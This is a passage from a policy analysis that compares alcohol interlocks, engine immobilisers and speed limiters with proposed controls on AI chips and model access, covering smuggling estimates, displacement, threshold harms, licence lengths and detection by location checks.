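The calculation subtracts nothing for displacement to other cars because the 67% reduction already accounts for it, since re-arrests count whichever car the driver was using. *Enhancing the Use of Vehicle Alcohol Interlocks With Emerging Technology* reports that, in a sample of New Mexico drivers with interlocks, 1.9% were re-arrested in a car without one, making up 76% of all re-arrests. The total re-arrest rate was therefore about 2.5%. If that is a third of what it would have been without the programme, the original rate was about 7.6%. On that assumption, the 0.6% re-arrested in the equipped car represent a 92% reduction, and switching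 cars may have reduced the programme's benefit by up to 25 percentage points.

### A lock on every new car

The best measurement of displacement, in which thieves turn to unprotected cars, comes from the engine immobiliser. This electronic lock keeps a car from starting unless the key sends the right code, and the EU made it compulsory in new cars from October 1998. *The engine immobiliser* (2016), a study of the Netherlands, estimated that it cut car theft by 40% after accounting for displacement. *The great American car crime decline* (Farrell, 2025) gives the reduction before that adjustment as 60%, so displacement cancelled about a third of the benefit. An earlier draft of the Dutch study, *The Engine Immobilizer* (van Ours and Vollaard, 2013), put the net reduction at 50%.

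The study's design was strong because the law applied to cars by year of manufacture, not by risk of theft, so the researchers could compare the same models with and without the device. Farrell thinks the 40% figure is still too low, because thieves find fewer easy targets as owners scrap unprotected cars. Van Ours and Vollaard estimate that replacing nearly all the cars on the road takes about 25 years.

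The immobiliser was better at stopping casual thieves than professional ones. In Britain, theft for joyriding almost disappeared, while theft for resale did not. Thieves took about ten years to find a way to disable the device, whereas NVIDIA's mining limiter lasted about 15 months.

Chip smuggling is closer to theft for resale than to joyriding, so the 40% figure may be too optimistic for chips. A car owner also wants the immobiliser to work, whereas the owner of a diverted chip wants its controls to fail. The comparison fits better when someone steals chips from a lawful data centre, because a licence the thief cannot renew would protect the owner.

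### The same calculation for chips

If a control stopped 67% of an estimated 450,000 smuggled chips, about 150,000 would still get through. O’Gara and colleagues note that developers of the most capable models typically train them on more than 100,000 H100s, so the remaining chips would be enough for a large cluster. Epoch AI estimates that between 211,000 and nearly 1.1 million chips were smuggled in 2024 and 2025, so the number getting through could range from about 70,000 to 360,000.

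Partial compliance is less useful for AI controls than for vehicle interlocks. Each drunk trip carries a small, separate risk, so a programme that stops a quarter of the trips removes about a quarter of the harm. Some AI harms depend on whether any single actor gets past a threshold, such as enough computing power to train a model that could help design a biological weapon. Stopping most of the people who try therefore does not help much.

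The chance that at least one actor succeeds is 1 − sⁿ, where s is the probability of stopping each actor and n is the number who try:

| Actors who try | Control stops 67% | Control stops 95% | Control stops 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 5% | 1% |
| 3 | 70% | 14% | 3% |
| 10 | 98% | 40% | 10% |
| 100 | Nearly 100% | 99% | 63% |

To keep the chance of at least one success below 5% with ten actors, a control would have to stop each of them about 99.5% of the time. The formula treats the attempts as independent. If they all depended on the same flaw in shared firmware, they would tend to succeed or fail together. The chance of at least one success would then be lower than the table shows, as low as 5% for ten actors in the 95% column, but if the control did fail, it would let everyone through at once.

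Few organisations can afford to train the most capable models, so controls on chips have to cover only a small number of actors. Controls on access to a finished model have to cover many more. An access control that stops 99% of dangerous users would still probably fail if 100 of them tried and one success was enough.

The 150,000 chips would also have to end up with one owner, or with owners willing to cooperate. Epoch AI cites reporters who found dozens of distributors in China, and one seller whose customers ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. Buyers of that size would not reach a threshold on their own, but the largest rings might supply someone who would. Two alleged schemes account for about 89% of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of documented diversions. The true share is likely to be lower, because investigators and reporters probably notice large schemes more easily. Even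 so, a control that stopped only the largest rings could do more to prevent a threshold harm than one that stopped two-thirds of all shipments at random.

Other AI harms, such as routine online fraud or a rival army running more AI agents, do grow in proportion to the computing power available. Smuggled chips provide roughly a third of China's AI computing power, so stopping 67% of them would cut the country's total by nearly a quarter if nothing replaced them.

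### Comparing the two domains

| Point of comparison | Alcohol interlocks | Controls on AI chips and models |
|---|---|---|
| Who evades, and with what budget | One person, often on a low income | A company, smuggling ring or government, with up to billions of dollars |
| Units and makers | About 676,000 devices in American cars in 2018 | About 22 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the end of 2025, from a few designers |
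| Spot checks | Police can stop a car if they have cause | Inspectors can visit a known data centre but not a hidden one |
| Substitutes | Another car, a taxi, a lift from a friend | Older, rented or Chinese chips, open-weight models, more efficient training |
| Updates | Mostly at service visits | Over a network, if the owner cooperates |
| Who bears a false lockout | The driver and household | The data centre and all its customers |

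The main advantage of regulating AI chips rather than vehicles is that fewer companies make them. O'Gara and colleagues report that high-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, and that a few companies control their design and manufacture. A regulator could therefore reach nearly every new American-designed AI chip through a handful of firms. This advantage may shrink as Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and others design their own chips, and it does not extend to chips designed in China.

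The problem of older chips grows with every month of delay. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents was about 3% of the world's stock, which implies the total of 22 million in the table. None of that stock has a blocking mechanism. If the stock doubled every year after a rule took effect and owners scrapped nothing, new chips would make up seven-eighths of the total after three years. But the original 22 million would still be running, and a developer who needed 100,000 chips could look for them there.

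Roadside checks are hard even for cars. *Prevention of Drinking and Driving*, an older overview, notes that American police can catch an unlicensed driver only if they have cause to stop the vehicle. Washington and Oregon passed laws that let officers take the registration of anyone caught driving while suspended. A sticker on the car then gave police a reason to stop it and ask for a licence. Officials can't mark an undeclared data centre this way, so enforcement has to begin with sales records, failed checks or informants.

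The comparison is weakest on substitutes. A drunk driver who takes a taxi has removed the danger, but a developer who rents chips abroad can still train the same model. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that renting makes it unnecessary to import chips. The November 2026 US rule on remote access is meant to close that gap. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called it the first policy response to the NVIDIA smuggling scandal.

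Better methods can substitute for chips, and border checks cannot stop them. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the British foreign-policy institute Chatham House, argues that more efficient algorithms have weakened the link between chips and AI capability, citing DeepSeek as an example. If new methods halved the computing that a model needs, the 150,000 remaining chips would do the work of 300,000.

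A chip maker can send a fix to chips it has already sold, which carmakers could not do when thieves learned to defeat the immobiliser. AI Frontiers quotes a former Intel firmware engineer on how a firmware update could add location checks to existing chips. But smugglers would not install the update, and a thief with the maker's signing key could send one that shuts chips down.

False lockouts would also cost far more for AI chips than for vehicles. During the Intoxalock outage, drivers in four states reported missing work and losing income, according to Mugglehead's *Iowa breathalyzer company gets systems back online after 8-day cyberattack outage*. If a data centre had 100,000 chips that cost $30,000 each and lasted five years, an eight-day outage would waste about $13 million worth of chip time, not counting the losses of customers running services on those chips.

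### The nearest vehicle device for each AI control

| AI control | Nearest vehicle device | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Offline licensing | Alcohol interlock that locks when a service is overdue | The chip's owner may have engineers and a laboratory |
| Location verification | Electronic monitoring of a convicted driver | A missing signal may only mean that the chip is off |
| Attestation | Calibration check on an interlock | The chip reports on itself, with no technician present |
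| Limit on linked chips | Lorry speed limiter | Better training methods can make the limit matter less |
| Guarantee processor | ISA without an override | The rules could cover almost anything the chip computes |
| Licence-gated access | Engine immobiliser | One account can serve many people at once |
| Misuse classifier | Passive alcohol detector | It judges each request, not the user's condition |

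The immobiliser is a better model for access to AI models than for chips, because the company that holds the model wants the lock to work. After immobilisers stopped hot-wiring, thieves went after car keys, and the proxy services that resold access to Claude similarly went after accounts. An AI company that strengthens its filters should therefore expect more attacks on its identity checks.

European governments introduced speed limiters for lorries without the speed data needed to evaluate them. Regulators could avoid that mistake with AI chips by recording how owners link them before any limit on linking takes effect.

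### What follows for design

A control on AI chips has to reach the buyers who could do the most damage without burdening everyone else. The immobiliser cost about €50 a car, and the Dutch study found that 34 cars needed one to prevent a single theft, or about €1,700 per theft prevented. American law had encouraged manufacturers to protect the most frequently stolen models first. A similar approach to chips would start with very large orders and with countries where diversion is common. Smugglers can split a large order among front companies, so sellers would have to trace who owns each buyer. Avellar and Grunewald recommend software that searches corporate records for such links before a sale, but note that it cannot monitor what happens afterwards.

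The control should be working when the chip leaves the factory. The share of new Dutch cars with an immobiliser rose from about 20% in 1994 to 100% in 1998, as the EU rule approached. Twenty years after the device appeared, almost 90% of Dutch cars on the road had one, compared with about a third of American cars. A factory requirement can still be phased in. CSET recommends that companies first test location checks of their own choosing, after which BIS could require the ones that work. By contrast, the seat-belt interlock reached nearly every new American car at once, and Congress abolished the requirement about 14 months later.

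Drivers in the ISA trials who most needed the limiter overrode it most, so letting a chip's owner override its controls would defeat their purpose. Hospitals and power companies may still need an override. A workable compromise would be a temporary emergency code, issued by an independent body, that leaves a record. The chip could also slow down instead of stopping when its licence ends, which would make a mistaken lockout less harmful.

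The length of a licence involves a trade-off between cutting off diverted chips quickly and keeping lawful ones running when the issuer fails. The following figures assume that licences expire on evenly spread dates and that owners hold no spares:

| Licence length | Lawful chips stopped by an eight-day outage | Average time a diverted chip runs after the issuer cuts it off |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | All | 3.5 days |
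| 30 days | 27% | 15 days |
| 90 days | 9% | 45 days |

A ten-day grace period, built into the chip in advance, would prevent every stoppage in the table but would also let a diverted chip run for ten more days. Intoxalock improvised an extension of that length four days into its outage, when some cars were already stuck. A second issuer with separate staff and systems would help with longer failures but would also give attackers another target. For the largest clusters, a 90-day licence may be too long, because a diverted cluster could finish a training run before the licence expired.

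Chips that do not report need more attention than chips that do. In Washington state, no agency is responsible for tracking whether convicted drivers install the interlock, and more than half never do. CSET wants a single body to know the intended location of each chip, even after several resales, and a certified third party to run the servers so that chip makers do not police their own customers. This register would show which chips had stopped reporting, but a missing report alone proves little, since CSIS points out that large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once.

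Interlock programmes face a similar problem when a car is hardly driven. Service centres can flag a low odometer reading, and a court can require breath tests on days when the offender does not drive. For chips, the regulator could pick idle ones at random and ask the owner to switch them on and respond to a check. Owners who failed would get an unannounced visit. Rehman points out that nuclear inspectors already make such visits.

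### The case against the vehicle model

Interlock studies can make partial success look better than it would be for AI. They measure drivers who have little money, seldom plan their evasion, and do limited harm with each offence. A 67% reduction among these drivers is no reason to expect the same from a chip control that faces a hostile government, and even a 67% reduction might not prevent a harm that occurs once a threshold is crossed.

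Chatham House concludes more broadly that a determined opponent will get around any single point of control. It wants governments to combine limits on training, on queries to AI models and on cloud access, because evading all of them is harder. If three independent checks each stopped 67% of attempts and everyone had to pass all three, only about 4% would get through (0.33³). But the checks often guard different routes, and when an evader can choose a route, the weakest check matters most. A company with its own smuggled chips avoids the cloud provider's check, and one that downloads an open-weight model avoids the limit on queries.

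A control can also drive away lawful buyers. CSIS draws a parallel with Spain, Portugal and Switzerland, which reconsidered buying the American F-35 fighter partly because they worried about US control through its software. If a fifth of foreign buyers moved to suppliers without the control, it could cover at most 80% of foreign buyers, however well it worked. Convicted drivers cannot choose a manufacturer whose devices ignore alcohol, so vehicle data cannot be used to estimate this loss.

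### Delay and detection

Even critics of chip controls accept that the controls slow an opponent down. CSIS writes that they can delay China's progress but not decisively block it, and Chatham House accepts that Chinese companies have less computing power because of them. Delay is useful even against a threshold harm if defenders use the time, for example to patch software before attackers get a model that can exploit it, but otherwise it only postpones the harm.

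Detection has an advantage over blocking because a tracker has to catch a repeat smuggler only once, while a blocking device has to work against every actor. If a location check had a 25% chance of exposing each shipment, a ring that made three shipments would have a 58% chance of exposure, and one that made ten would have a 94% chance (1 − 0.75¹⁰). This calculation fails if smugglers learn to pass the check, because all their shipments would then escape for the same reason. Epoch AI adds that catching a repeat offender can also reveal earlier shipments. It assumes that journalists and authorities have found about a quarter of diverted computing power, a figure based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud.

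Electronic monitoring of drink-drivers is a precedent for a tracker that restrains people without blocking them. *Prevention of Drinking and Driving* describes a seven-year study in which fewer than 3% of offenders reoffended while monitored, and more reoffended after monitoring ended. Those offenders were on probation, and a court could punish them quickly. In Maryland's second interlock trial, where officials stopped acting on the logs, the device's benefit was little more than half what it had been in the first trial.

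Warnings from chips may not lead anyone to act. Avellar and Grunewald describe BIS as underfunded and reliant on outdated technology, and they think even the $450 million requested for 2027 would not close the gap. They suggest using accredited private auditors for some checks. The bill before Congress would leave a diverted chip running, and American inspectors cannot seize one in China, so detection would mostly help by exposing the sellers and stopping their next shipment.
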